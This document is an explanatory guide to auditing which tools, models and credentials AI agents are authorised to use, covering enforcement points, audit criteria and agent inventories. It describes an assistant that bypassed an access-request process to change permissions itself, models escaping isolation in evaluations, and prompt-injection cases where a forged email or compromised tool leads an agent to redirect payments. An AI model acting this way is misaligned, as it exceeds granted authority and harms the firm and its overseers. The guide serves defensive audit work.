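# Authorisation of AI tools and language models in audits of agentic systems

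## How AI agents are given authority to act

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment service. On its own, a model only produces text, and it can read a firm's mail or move its money only if someone has given it the tools to do so. An authorisation audit establishes which models and tools an agent had permission to use, who granted each permission and when, whether the permissions were wider than the work required, whether anything enforced them, and whether the records prove all this.

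*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI applications to tools and data. CISA (2026), the United States cyber security agency, released joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its notice lists risks including privilege escalation, where a system gains more power than anyone intended, and accountability gaps, where nobody can say afterwards who decided on an action.

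In an invented example, a firm uses one agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. The agent has eight tools: read inbox, read invoices, read purchase orders, read vendor record, draft payment, send email, change vendor record and release payment. The firm requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000. An auditor is examining the period from 1 January to 30 June 2026, in which the agent made 40,000 tool calls, about 220 a day. Each tool call is one request to run one tool with particular arguments.

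The eight tools carry very different risks. Four only read data, and a draft payment moves no money until it is released. An email cannot be recalled once it leaves the firm. The vendor record holds the bank account that the firm will pay, so changing the record can redirect money without altering a payment.

### One tool call, step by step

The harness is ordinary software between the model and the firm's systems that offers the model tools, runs its calls and returns the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) does not count the model's weights or the environment on which the agent works as part of the harness. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has read an invoice for $3,200 and found the matching purchase order.

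1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the arguments that the tool takes.
2. The model returns a structured request. Here it contains the name of the draft payment tool, a vendor number, an invoice number and the amount.
3. The harness reads the request and, if no rule stops it, runs the tool. To get into the payment service it presents a stored credential, which is a key, token or certificate that the service accepts.
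4. The payment service checks the credential and writes the draft.
5. The harness returns the result to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes.

The two largest American developers document the same process, in which the model requests an action, other code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps and gives every call an identifier, which must be returned with the result. An auditor can use that identifier to match each request with its outcome if the firm kept both.

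The power to pay comes from the credential and the service that accepts it, and neither has to be visible to the model. If the same model runs in a harness without the payment credential, no payment will be made, however many requests it outputs.

Some tools don't follow this sequence. Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and code execution on its own servers. The customer's application enables the tool, and a search has usually finished before the application sees any trace of it. When that happens, the customer's code can't refuse a particular search, so the important decision is whether to enable the tool in the first place.

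The list of tools in step 1 can also change. OpenAI's newer models can search for extra tools and load them mid-conversation, and a developer can restrict the model to a subset of the tools listed. Under the draft text of the Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools may change over time and may depend on the authorisation sent with the request. An auditor who copies the list from a settings page therefore learns only what the agent could call at that time.

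### Three decisions called authorisation

People in the same firm will say "authorised" of three separate decisions.

| Decision | Who takes it | What it settles | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for use | The organisation | Whether staff may use a model or tool at all | A register entry or minutes |
| Grant | Whoever configures the agent | Whether this agent gets the tool, and within what limits | A dated change to the configuration |
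| Call decision | Software or a person, each time | Whether this request goes ahead | A log entry or a signed approval |

A grant is the act or setting that gives an agent a capability. It includes who made the grant and when, its limits, and when it ends. The scope of a grant is the operations, data, amounts and period it covers.

One decision can be properly made while another is missing. For example, a security team might approve a language model for summarising mail, and some months later a developer might connect the same model to the payment service. Anyone who then asks whether the model is authorised will truthfully be told yes, but that answer refers to the approval for use and doesn't establish whether anyone authorised the grant of access to the payment service.

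Another reason that approving a model by name gives little assurance is that the harness changes what the model does. OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during cyber security evaluations in July 2026. Gertler and colleagues report that, in a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in the research set-up. These figures are preliminary, come from the developer itself and cover only one evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating them as a general multiplier. Even if the effect were much smaller, a register of approved models that did not mention harnesses would omit something an approver would want to know.

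The gap between a grant and a decision on an individual call is easier to miss. Surapani and colleagues describe front-loaded authorisation, in which someone approves a broad tool or account before the work begins, when nobody yet knows what sequence of calls will follow. Permission to send email, as most services express it, doesn't specify a recipient or purpose. Such a grant allows the accounts-payable agent to email a supplier about a missing invoice, but also to send the supplier list to a stranger. Distinguishing between the two requires checking the individual call.

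Harnesses commonly let some actions run automatically, hold others for approval and prohibit the rest. Gertler and colleagues illustrate this with a research agent that searches and reads freely but needs its user's approval to sign in somewhere, upload a file or submit a form. The firm's $5,000 rule works similarly. A release of $3,200 needs only the grant and an automatic check, while a release of $7,400 also needs a human decision on that call, so an auditor should expect different records for the two.

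### Why a valid login proves so little

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do what it requests. The payment service in step 4 certainly authenticated the caller, but it may have had no way to check whether anyone had authorised the caller to draft this payment, to this vendor, for this purpose.

Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes a test of an AI assistant in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team had built the assistant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant abandoned the request form within seconds and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had attacked it. If it had been working through a shared administrator's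 account, as agents in quick demonstrations often do, the change would have looked legitimate, and the log would have recorded a service account but not who wanted the access or who agreed to it.

Sometimes a login doesn't show who acted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the American standards institute, reports that people commonly give agents their own work credentials. The log then names the employee for the agent's actions. Static API keys are worse, since anyone who obtains a key can use it and the service can't tell its users apart.

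Giving every agent a distinct identity does not prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable code, in a directory named SYSX. Engineers wanted the compiler to save usage statistics there, so they gave it a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

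Every check in the story passed. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from the engineers, with no way to specify which one to use for which file. He says the code was correct when written and became wrong when someone added the licence. A reviewer who read the compiler's code but not the licence would have found nothing wrong.

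The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler. It reads mail from anybody who has its address, and it holds a credential that moves the firm's money. Suppose an email that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details and urgently asks for payment that day. If the model acts on it, the calls to change the vendor record and release the payment both run with the firm's authority, and the payment service receives them from a known caller with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence, in which a user asks only for a summary of invoices but a message in the inbox leads to a payment. In their version, the task passes through a second agent, which is not told that it was read-only.

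Principals are the people, organisations and systems whose authority counts when something allows or refuses a call. The firm and the clerk who set the agent its task are both principals. The sender of the email is not, but the sender's words reach the model in the same stream of text as the clerk's. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Hardy's colleagues could change their system so that the compiler stated whose authority it was using. With a language model, a firm can reduce the confusion through training and careful prompts, but it can't count on removing it, so it has to limit what a confused agent can do.

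### The point at which a call can be stopped

The model's request in step 2 has no effect until the tool runs in step 3. The request is structured data with a tool name and arguments, so software can compare it with the grant, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. Software can also record each decision and the reason for it. The check has to come before the tool runs, because once a payment has left the bank, a log can only help explain the loss. Authorisation is useful to an auditor because it allows both control and a record at this point, which is also why Surapani and colleagues take the single tool call as their unit of analysis.

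The enforcement point is the place in the system where a tool call is allowed or refused. It may be in the harness, a gateway or the service itself, and its location affects how much information is available for the decision. It can't be in the prompt, because an instruction there never to release more than $5,000 without approval is more text for the model to read. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context, separate from any enforced permission rule. Surapani and colleagues grant that safety training lowers the rate at which models propose forbidden actions, but object that compliance remains probabilistic and that a model's good behaviour leaves no evidence that anyone checked a policy.

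The draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to implement access controls, but it only recommends that client software log tool use for audit purposes and that a human always be able to deny a tool call. A product can therefore follow the specification and have no log to show an auditor.

Logs should include refused calls as well as successful ones. If a firm logs only completed payments, its record will look equally clean whether its payment limit works or was never switched on. Vuppala proposes recording each refused call in a log that the agent can't edit, with the caller, the resource, the reason for the refusal and a link to the request that started it.

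Checking calls one at a time can miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls, and no amount of logging fixes this. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where neither step is forbidden by itself. In accounts payable, an agent might change a bank account and then release a payment of $4,900. Both calls fall within the agent's grants, and the payment is below the limit for human approval.

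### Testing a control

A control, such as the $5,000 rule, is a rule or procedure that is meant to prevent or detect a failure and that an auditor can test. Auditors test the $5,000 rule twice, to answer a different question each time.

In the test of design, the auditor checks whether the control would prevent the failure if everyone and everything followed it. The auditor reads the rule and the configuration, then follows one payment from invoice to bank. They check whether the limit applies to every route by which the agent can release money, whether it still applies if the agent pays an $8,000 invoice in two halves, and whether the agent can press the approval button itself. Vuppala points out that if the agent can approve its own payments, the record of approval means nothing.

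The test of operation checks whether the control worked throughout the period. The auditor takes releases above $5,000 from January to June and checks each for an approval from an authorised person, dated before the money moved. A release for which the control was missing or did not work is an exception. Releases below the limit need some attention too, in case the system recorded the amounts wrongly or the agent split a larger bill.

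Live trials fall between the two. Vuppala recommends running the same access request three ways: through the proper approval path, with pressure on the agent to grant access directly, and with a simulated timeout to see whether a retry creates a duplicate. All three begin with the same successful sign-in, and only the designated approver's decision should change what the user can see. An auditor could test the payment limit in a similar way in an afternoon. The result would be good evidence of how the system behaved that afternoon, but weak evidence of how it behaved in February, when the configuration may have been different.

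For February, the auditor relies on audit evidence, which is anything that supports a conclusion well enough for another competent person to check it. This includes configuration histories, logs, approval records, and the results of the auditor's own tests. The weight of evidence depends on its source. A log on a server the agent cannot alter carries more weight than a file in the agent's own workspace. If the model writes "approved by finance" in its summary of a payment, that is evidence only that the model wrote those words, and the auditor needs separate evidence of the approval.

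Software can compare all 40,000 calls with the limits in the configuration, since a tool name and an amount are easy to read. Establishing on whose authority each call ran takes longer, because the call itself may contain little of this information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of its 28 July 2026 release includes a sample call as sent over the network. The sample names the tool ("search"), the argument ("otters"), and the client software with its version number, but has no field for the person who wanted the search or the task it was for. Some tokens and delegation standards can carry part of that information. Where a firm doesn't use them, the auditor has to recover it from approval records and the history of who configured the agent.

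## Choosing the rules to audit against

An auditor can call something a failure only by comparing it with a rule. Auditors call these rules criteria and agree them with the firm before testing starts, because an auditor who picks them afterwards can fit them to the results. No single text covers the accounts-payable agent, so its auditor has to assemble criteria from sources that vary widely in how binding they are.

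Binding law comes first, since the firm can't opt out of it. Control catalogues, which are long lists of safeguards from a standards body, bind only organisations required to use them by law or contract. Government guidance and voluntary standards bind a firm that has promised to follow them, and otherwise describe good practice. The firm's own policy has little legal weight, but findings based on it are often the hardest to dispute, because managers can't easily argue with a rule they wrote.

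An auditor can also only hold the firm to guidance that had been published when the firm acted. The six-agency guidance on agents came out four months into the audit period, so an auditor can't fault the firm for ignoring it in March. Surapani and colleagues published their seven requirements for agent authorisation in September, after the period had ended. An auditor can still use later texts to recommend improvements, provided the recommendations are kept separate from the exceptions.

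### What European law requires

The EU AI Act attaches most of its duties on logging and human oversight to systems it classes as high-risk. Four articles bear on authorisation:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically over its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, intervene in its operation and interrupt it.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
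- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with authority to act, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability, but not the architecture for achieving them. None of the four articles mentions a tool grant or a spending limit, and a log could meet Article 12 without showing who gave the agent its payment tool. Their reading of Article 14 is stricter than what many products implement. They consider a consent screen shown only before the work starts insufficient, because people must be able to stop the agent while it runs.

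The six-month minimum is short for an audit like this one. A firm that kept its logs for exactly six months would delete the entries for 1 January around 1 July, when the auditor arrived.

The high-risk class is narrower than many firms assume. Annex III of the Act lists fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and the credit scoring of individuals, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Paying suppliers is not a listed field. Even in a listed field, Article 6(3) exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work without materially influencing a decision, though a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

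An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The four articles therefore supply no criterion for the accounts-payable agent. The auditor should still record that conclusion and the reasons for it, because it could change if the firm gives the agent a new job. Other binding rules may apply, such as data protection law where invoices contain personal details. Surapani and colleagues warn that the audit rules in such regimes assume one application and one transaction, so they work poorly when work passes through several agents.

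### NIST's control catalogue

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must apply it to their systems, while private firms use it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's work on agents is not binding but often influences what supervisors and buyers expect, especially in finance.

NIST wrote the catalogue for ordinary systems, but much of it also applies to agents. For example, its control on least privilege, the principle that an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs, already covers processes that act on a user's behalf. The controls below matter most for authorisation.

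| Control | What it requires | What it leaves open for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Approve, review and remove accounts, and specify each account's privileges | Whether each agent needs an account of its own |
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | Enforce the access that the organisation has approved | Whether a call serves the task. A confused agent with a valid credential can pass |
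| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Identify duties that different individuals must hold, and set access to match | Whether an agent counts as an individual |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | How precisely anyone must describe the agent's task |
| Component inventory (CM-8) | Keep an accurate inventory, at a level of detail the organisation chooses | Whether models, tools and prompts appear in it |
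| Change control (CM-3) | Review, approve and record the types of change the organisation has chosen to control | Whether a new tool or a replacement model is such a change |
| Logging (AU-2, AU-3, AU-9) | Choose the events to log, record what happened, when, where and who was involved, and protect the records | Whether "who" includes the person who set the agent its task |

Separation of duties (AC-5) needs the closest reading. In many accounts departments, one person changes a supplier's bank details and another releases the money, so that neither can divert a payment alone. The accounts-payable agent has tools for both tasks. Because AC-5 concerns the duties of individuals, the firm could argue that it doesn't apply to software. It is better to treat the agent as a single holder of both duties, since an outsider who steers it could both change the bank details and release the money.

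Many of the controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it reviews accounts. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives steps for assessing each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms. It can't supply the missing values, so if the organisation hasn't filled in a blank, the auditor can report only the omission.

NIST intends to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls with adjustments and extra guidance for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* names five proposed use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of 20 October 2026, neither of those two had a draft. NIST had released only a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline for predictive AI (January 2026). No supplier can yet truthfully claim that its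 product meets a NIST overlay for agents.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed its COSAiS project to match, but older documents keep the old wording, so searches may need both terms.

### The NCCoE's questions

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems with commercial products, has focused on identity in its work on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible project and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April.

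Much of their concept paper consists of questions, such as how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorisation in a tamper-resistant log. An auditor of the accounts-payable agent faces the same questions but can't use them as audit criteria. The proposed project would also cover only agents inside an enterprise at first, so it would include the firm's own agent but not an unknown supplier's agent that sends it invoices.

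*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned". NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It has not yet published a draft project description. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a separate request for information on agent security through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The request closed on 9 March and may lead to technical guidelines.

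The staff who run the identity project argue in the NIST post on shared credentials, which draws on the comments, that most of the weaknesses are decades-old identity problems and that existing standards provide the foundation for fixing them. This supports using SP 800-53's controls on accounts and access now, without waiting for the overlays.

### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) comes closest of the official texts to a list of controls for agents. CISA announced this joint guidance in May, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still urging organisations to review it in July.

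One of its scenarios closely resembles the running case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

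Several of the agencies' recommendations would have helped, and an auditor can turn each of them into a test:

- Keep a registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.
- Restrict tools to an approved list that includes their versions.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing authority on without approval, an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.
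- Check identity and authorisation at every request through a central decision point.
- Require human approval before high-impact actions, and let designers or operators decide which actions those are, never the agent.
- Log tool use in a form people can read, and give agents no write access to the logs.

The agencies leave readers to define "periodically" and "high impact", set a retention period for logs, and decide which role may grant a tool. They also address different readers in different chapters. The advice on approved tools and recorded grants is mainly for developers and vendors, though operators may refer to it when choosing a product. A firm that bought its agent could therefore argue that the advice was meant for the seller, but this argument is weak if the firm configured the tools itself, as the accounts-payable firm did.

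The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can change bank details and release money fails that test, so an auditor who applied it literally could stop there. But the agencies also explain how to put human approval around high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never received such work, and the disclaimer describes the material as general and no substitute for professional advice. It is therefore sensible to ask whether the firm has adopted the guidance. If it hasn't, the auditor can look for a dated decision, by someone senior enough, to accept the risk of letting an agent pay suppliers.

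### Voluntary standards and lists

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and risk assessments through which an organisation governs its AI. Its annex includes controls on event logs and on documenting the tools a system uses. Independent bodies can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for governing AI, but the standard doesn't specify which permissions a given agent may hold, so the auditor still has to check the permissions each agent has been given.

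Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is voluntary and more specific to agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, but leaves each organisation to set those limits. It also advises them to keep people meaningfully accountable. Surapani and colleagues count traceability and auditability among the framework's requirements.

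The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, from a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, lists ten risks, including tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. A firm can't breach a list of risks, so the list makes a poor audit criterion, but it is a quick way to check draft criteria for gaps.

### Seven requirements from research

Surapani and colleagues derived seven requirements from failures described in the literature. In the terms used here, they are:

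1. Attributability (R1). Every call traces back through a verified delegation chain, the sequence of principals through which authority passed from a person to the agent that made the call.
2. Explicit delegation (R2). A grant states the permitted operations, resources, recipients, period and purpose, and how far the holder may pass the authority on, in a form that an enforcement point can evaluate.
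3. Monotonic attenuation (R3). Nobody in the chain passes on more authority than they received.
4. Aggregation bounds (R4). The task limits what an agent may learn by combining sources, even if it may read each source separately.
5. Temporal validity (R5). Authority ends when the task ends or someone withdraws it, even if the token has not expired.
6. Runtime enforcement (R6). A control independent of the model and its prompt can refuse or change each call before it runs.
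7. Tamper-resistant audit (R7). Records resist alteration, lead back to responsible people, and contain enough to reconstruct an incident.

These can fill gaps. R1 answers the question SP 800-53 leaves open about the person behind the agent, and R2 adds a purpose to what would otherwise be only a list of permissions. All seven concern authority directly, unlike the AI Act's articles.

Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that their seven requirements have limited authority. They don't claim that the set is minimal or complete, and offer it for criticism and extension. It rests on a narrative review of 89 sources, chosen from about 180, and many of the 89 had not been peer reviewed. They also note that no regulation mandates the requirements.

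Most firms also cannot buy tools that meet some of the requirements. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found that none fully covered R4. Two of the set-ups they assessed, a Model Context Protocol server with standard authorisation and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, did not cover R3 at all. An auditor who made all seven requirements mandatory would record exceptions against careful and careless firms alike, and neither would have a practical way to clear them.

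For a single agent with fixed tools in one organisation, Surapani and colleagues would put R1 and R6 first, call R7 important for compliance, and leave the rest for later hardening. This ranking suits the accounts-payable agent, except that it treats R5 as less urgent because the delegation chain is short and under one organisation's control. A short chain doesn't make an old grant safer, and this agent can use its payment credential for months after the person who approved it has changed jobs. For an agent that handles money, R5 should rank with R1 and R6.

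R4 doesn't cover the case in which the agent changes a bank account and then pays into it, because R4 concerns information and the danger there comes from a pair of actions. The old accounting rule on separation of duties is a better criterion.

### From a broad requirement to a test

The firm's own policy supplies the values that outside texts leave blank, such as the $5,000 limit. It shouldn't be the only source, since a firm with an undemanding policy would pass easily. An auditor can take the duty from an outside text that the firm has accepted, take the number from the firm's policy, and record how both sides interpret any ambiguous word.

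The $5,000 rule raises one such doubt. Two payments of $4,000 on an $8,000 invoice comply with a rule about "any payment above $5,000". If the auditor applied the limit to the whole invoice without telling the firm, they would be recording an exception to a rule the firm never made. The auditor should ask the firm what it means before testing. If it means the literal wording, the auditor reports split payments as a weakness in the control's design.

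A testable statement specifies which items to check, what condition they must meet and when they must meet it, so that two auditors with the same records would reach the same answer. "Apply least privilege" is not testable in this sense. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a firm answer each item on their checklist with evidence, such as a policy document, log excerpt or test result, and never with an assertion.

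Suppose the invented firm adopted SP 800-53 in its security policy before January 2026. It has also agreed that the inventory and change controls cover the agent's tools and model, and that the people "involved" in a logged event include whoever gave the agent its task. Five of SP 800-53's broad requirements then become the following tests.

| Broad requirement | Testable statement for 1 January to 30 June 2026 | Evidence that would satisfy it |
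|---|---|---|
| Keep an accurate inventory (CM-8) | On every day of the period, the harness ran only the approved model and offered it only the eight approved tools | Dated versions of the approved list, the configuration history, and a comparison with the tool and model names in all 40,000 call records |
| Approve changes before they take effect (CM-3) | Before the agent first used each tool, a person entitled to do so approved that grant and its scope | The approval with its author and date, the list of people entitled to approve on that date, and the log entry for the first call |
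| Apply least privilege (AC-6) | The agent's payment credential could draft and release payments from the supplier account and could do nothing else | The payment service's own record of the credential's permissions, with every change in the period, and a test call outside them that the service refuses |
| Have a person approve payments above $5,000 (the firm's policy) | For every release above $5,000, a designated approver approved that vendor and that amount before the money moved | A complete list of releases from the payment service, approval records that the agent cannot write to, and the list of approvers on each date |
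| Log important events and protect the log (AU-2, AU-3, AU-9) | Every vendor change and payment release has an entry with its time, arguments, outcome, agent and task-setter, and the agent could not alter the log | A match between the log and the records of the vendor and payment systems, and the access rights to the log store throughout the period |

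## Finding every agent, model, tool and credential

The accounts-payable agent could pass all five of those tests while another agent in the firm uses a copy of its payment credential to release money. Before drawing any sample, the auditor therefore needs a full list of the firm's agents, the models and tools they use, and the credentials they present.

Auditors draw a sample from a set of items called the population. If they use the firm's own register of agents as the population, they can't select an agent missing from the register, however large the sample. The missing agents probably also differ from the registered ones, since someone who skipped registration may have skipped approval and logging too. A clean result therefore applies only to the registered agents.

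Even official registers can be unreliable. The GAO, which audits the US federal government, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories of AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Some lacked required details, such as the stage a project had reached, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. These are mostly errors in existing entries, so they don't show how many systems the inventories left out.

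### Where to look

The best check on a register is a record kept for another purpose. For example, a model supplier bills for usage by unregistered agents as well as registered ones. Each kind of record has its own gaps, so the auditor needs several kinds.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Login-system records | Accounts and service identities that signed in | Agents that use an employee's login |
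| Cloud and API bills | Accounts and keys that paid for model use | Free services, local models, and agents that share a key |
| Network and gateway logs | Connections to model providers | The program behind a connection, local models, and laptops away from the firm's network |
| Code repositories | Agent code, tool definitions, and keys left in files | Agents that staff assemble inside a vendor's product |
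| Connector settings in mail, file and sales systems | Access that employees have given to AI services | Scripts that hold their own keys |
| MCP configurations | Servers from which an agent can load tools | Tools that an agent reaches without MCP |

Home-made agents are the hardest to find. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared the traces that two agents left on one Windows workstation. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left all six kinds of trace they looked for, including installed extensions and configuration folders. A short Python script that imitated an agent's behaviour left only two: a connection to the model provider and a command shell it had started. A software inventory of that machine would have listed Python but not the agent.

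Ordinary build tools open connections and run commands, as agents do, so watching for suspicious behaviour isn't enough to identify agents. Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Some of the harmless programs were copies of an agent that connected to a non-AI service instead of a model. Two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged every copy. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of them and found each agent in most runs. They acknowledge that a trial on one workstation is too small to rank products. For an auditor, the more important limitation is that only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently, so a single scan in July is poor evidence about an agent that someone ran occasionally in February.

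Once the records are in, the auditor matches them:

1. Export every record for the whole period. A register printed on 1 July may omit an agent that someone deleted in March.
2. Match on stable identifiers, such as an account number or a key's reference, because people rename agents. The working papers should never contain the keys themselves.
3. Match in both directions. Going from the register to the other records exposes entries with no activity behind them, and going from those records to the register exposes unregistered agents.
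4. Explain every mismatch and keep the evidence. An unmatched identity may be a test copy of a registered agent, an automation with no language model in it, or an agent that nobody registered.

The fourth step depends on employees' cooperation. NCSC's *Shadow IT* recommends not blaming staff who adopt unapproved technology, because punishing one person makes colleagues reluctant to disclose what they use. An auditor can ask staff about undeclared agents before the matching starts and separately report the ones they disclose.

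Software can do some of the matching continuously. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a scheduled program that compares the systems in trace logs with the register and creates an entry marked for review when it finds no match. The program also records every search, including those that find nothing. An auditor could use those records to show that the firm was checking its register in February. However, the program reads only the log sources connected to it, so it misses any agent that sends no traces to them.

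### What each entry needs

An auditable register needs more than names. Each entry needs at least seven fields, and the auditor should be able to check each field against something outside the register.

| Field | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent | Staff records, and a conversation with that person |
| Purpose | The task, in enough detail to exclude other tasks | The approval and a sample of actual work |
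| Model and version | Provider, exact version, route, and any fallback | The model name in the call records |
| Tools | Each tool, its version, and the operations it allows | The lists the harness sent to the model |
| Credentials | A reference to each one, and the service that accepts it | The service's own list of credentials |
| Data reached | The systems and kinds of data the agent can read or change | Permissions in those systems |
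| Approval reference | A link to the decision that allowed this combination | The decision itself |

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends a separate register of approved tools that lists each tool's owner, business reason, the data it can reach, known side effects, approved version and review date. Side effects are easy to leave out. For example, a "change vendor record" tool can redirect a payment.

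Microsoft recommends giving every agent a dedicated identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, instead of a shared secret or reused service account. This also makes the inventory easier, because each agent appears separately in the login records. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories, so an agent that hands work to other agents needs more than one inventory entry.

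The search for credentials should start from the services that accept them, not from the agents. The auditor gets a list from the payment service of every credential that can draft or release a payment, then traces each one to a registered agent, another program or a person. A credential that nobody can explain is a finding, even if no agent appears to be using it.

### The model needs its own approval

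Replacing an agent's model changes what chooses the tool calls, and sometimes also which company receives the firm's data, yet registers often treat the model as a technical detail of the agent. Canale and Soulis note that in most agents and developer kits a single environment variable, a setting outside the program's code, can redirect requests to a different model service. Someone can make that change without updating the agent's register entry.

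A usable approved-model list gives the provider, the model, the exact version and the route requests take to reach it. The same model may be available from its developer, through a cloud platform or through an aggregator, a company that resells many models through one interface. The network log shows a connection to the aggregator whichever model is used, so the auditor needs the aggregator's usage records or the agent's own call records to identify the model.

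Approval also has to cover the data and the tools. A firm might allow a model to summarise published reports but not to read invoices that contain bank details, or to draft payments but not to release them. A register with a single "approved" column can't record these limits. The auditor should compare the combination of model, data and tools with the approval.

Hosted aliases make it harder to establish which model version an agent used. An alias is a general name that the provider assigns to one version and can later reassign to another. If the accounts-payable agent's configuration contains an alias, the model can change while the configuration history shows no change. Many providers return, with each response, the name of the version that produced it, and the firm should log that name alongside the one it requested. A firm can also specify a fixed version, so that the model changes only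 when the firm changes it, for as long as the provider keeps that version available.

Fallback models cause a similar problem. A harness or gateway may send a request to a second model when the first is overloaded or unavailable, and that second model needs approval for the same data and tools. Fallbacks may be so rare that a sample misses them. If a fallback model chose 40 of the agent's 40,000 tool calls, a random sample of 60 calls would miss all 40 about 94% of the time. Comparing the model name in all 40,000 records with the approved list takes little more effort and would find every one, provided the log names the model that answered.

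### Why a list of tools is hard to fix

An MCP server supplies its list of tools when the client software asks for it, so whoever runs the server decides what the list contains. *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's user forum, describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user signs in, and others that choose their tools after detecting the type of project. An auditor who connects without signing in would see a much shorter list than the agent does.

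Before the Model Context Protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, lists of tools could vary from one connection to another. A list from one connection during the audit period, January to June, therefore isn't proof of what another connection received. According to the project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lists no longer vary between connections. They can still change over time.

A log with no change notifications is weak evidence that a server's tools stayed the same. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* quotes the earlier rule, under which servers that declared support for notifications "should" send one when their tool list changed. Under the July revision, Model Context Protocol documentation explains, a client receives these notifications only on a stream it has opened for them. A saved, dated copy of each list the harness sent to the model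 is better evidence.

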